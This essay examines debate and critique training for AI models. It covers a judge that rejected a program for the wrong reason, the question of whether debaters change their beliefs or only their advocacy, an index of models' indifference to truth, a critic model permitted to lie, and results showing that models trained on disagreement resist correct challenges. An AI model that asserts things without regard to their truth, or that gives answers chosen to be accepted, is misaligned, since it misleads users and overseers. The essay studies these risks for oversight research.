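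One of Arcadia's examples shows how a damaging critique can be right for a bad reason. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. For a centre with two neighbours, its formula gave 6. A weak critique wrongly agreed with this answer, and the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. The most damaging critique gave the true answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

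In fact the answer is 5. The walk needs one step to reach a neighbour and one to return to the centre. If *E* is the average number of further steps it then needs, half the time it finishes in one step, and half the time it goes back to the neighbour it has already visited and must return:

*E* = 1 + ½(1 + *E*), so *E* = 3

which makes 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 steps in all. The judge was right to reject the program but had accepted a false calculation. If verdicts were the reward, training would have reinforced both the useful idea of checking a small case and the mistake in carrying it out.

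### Conviction or better advocacy

Training could change what a debater believes or only how well it argues. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, it more likely changed only how well the model argued. The reward compared two speeches for the same answer, so the model could not earn more by favoring the correct answer. It also defended both answers to every question, so it had no consistent side to become convinced of. It might still have learned to argue wholeheartedly for whichever answer it was assigned, but the researchers didn't ask the trained model what it believed.

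The generator in the DeepMind experiment could change its answer, so its training might also affect its beliefs. The verdicts can't show whether its accuracy fell in the runs without a critic because it became worse at mathematics or because it gave answers that would be accepted even when it could work out the correct ones.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. The paper's project page describes an index of this indifference to truth, based on the correlation between how likely a model thinks a statement is to be true and whether the model asserts it. The index is near 0 when the model's assertions closely follow its beliefs or systematically contradict them, and near 1 when the two are unrelated.

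A debater whose sides are assigned by coin toss should score near 1 on the index during debates, however honest it is elsewhere, so its answers outside debates are more informative. If training has taught it only to play a role, those answers should follow its beliefs as closely as before. If it has also become indifferent to the truth outside debates, the index will rise there too. If training has shifted its beliefs toward whatever it was rewarded for asserting, the index may stay low despite the change.

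This matters for the DeepMind scheme because the generator and critic are the same model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the generator's first answer, so it's acceptable for the critic to lie. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. But training the critic also changes the model that writes the answers. Kenton and colleagues note that learning one role may interfere with learning the other, and that separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory. They haven't measured whether the critic's behaviour carries over into the generator's answers.

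There is some direct evidence that training on disagreement can make a model harder to persuade. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, had a model answer a question, write the strongest case against its answer, rule on that case and then answer again. They rewarded correct answers and correct rulings, but never the opposing case. They checked correctness against known answers instead of using a judge. After training, they tested the models on 327 questions against 17 challengers, most of which were not used in training.

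| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Reached the right answer after a correct challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% → 88.9% | 84.1% → 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 25.1% → 89.5% | 93.2% → 55.4% |

Both models became much better at resisting bad arguments and much worse at accepting good ones. They did not simply become stubborn. For Qwen3-8B, the odds of holding firm when right were 6.0 times the odds of holding firm when wrong before training, and 9.1 times afterwards:

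(0.889 / 0.111) / (0.467 / 0.533) ≈ 9.1

So training made Qwen3-8B somewhat better at distinguishing good challenges from bad ones, but also more likely to keep its answers in general. Its score rose 35.6 points when it was right and the challenger was wrong, and fell 30.8 points when it was wrong and the challenger was right. At those rates, it would do worse overall than before training if correct challenges outnumbered incorrect ones by more than about 1.16 to 1.

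Abbasloo and Cheng penalized models as heavily for rejecting a correct challenge as for giving up a right answer, and the models still became less likely to yield. A debater trained on a judge's verdicts while defending an assigned answer gets no penalty for rejecting a correct challenge, and it loses whenever it concedes.
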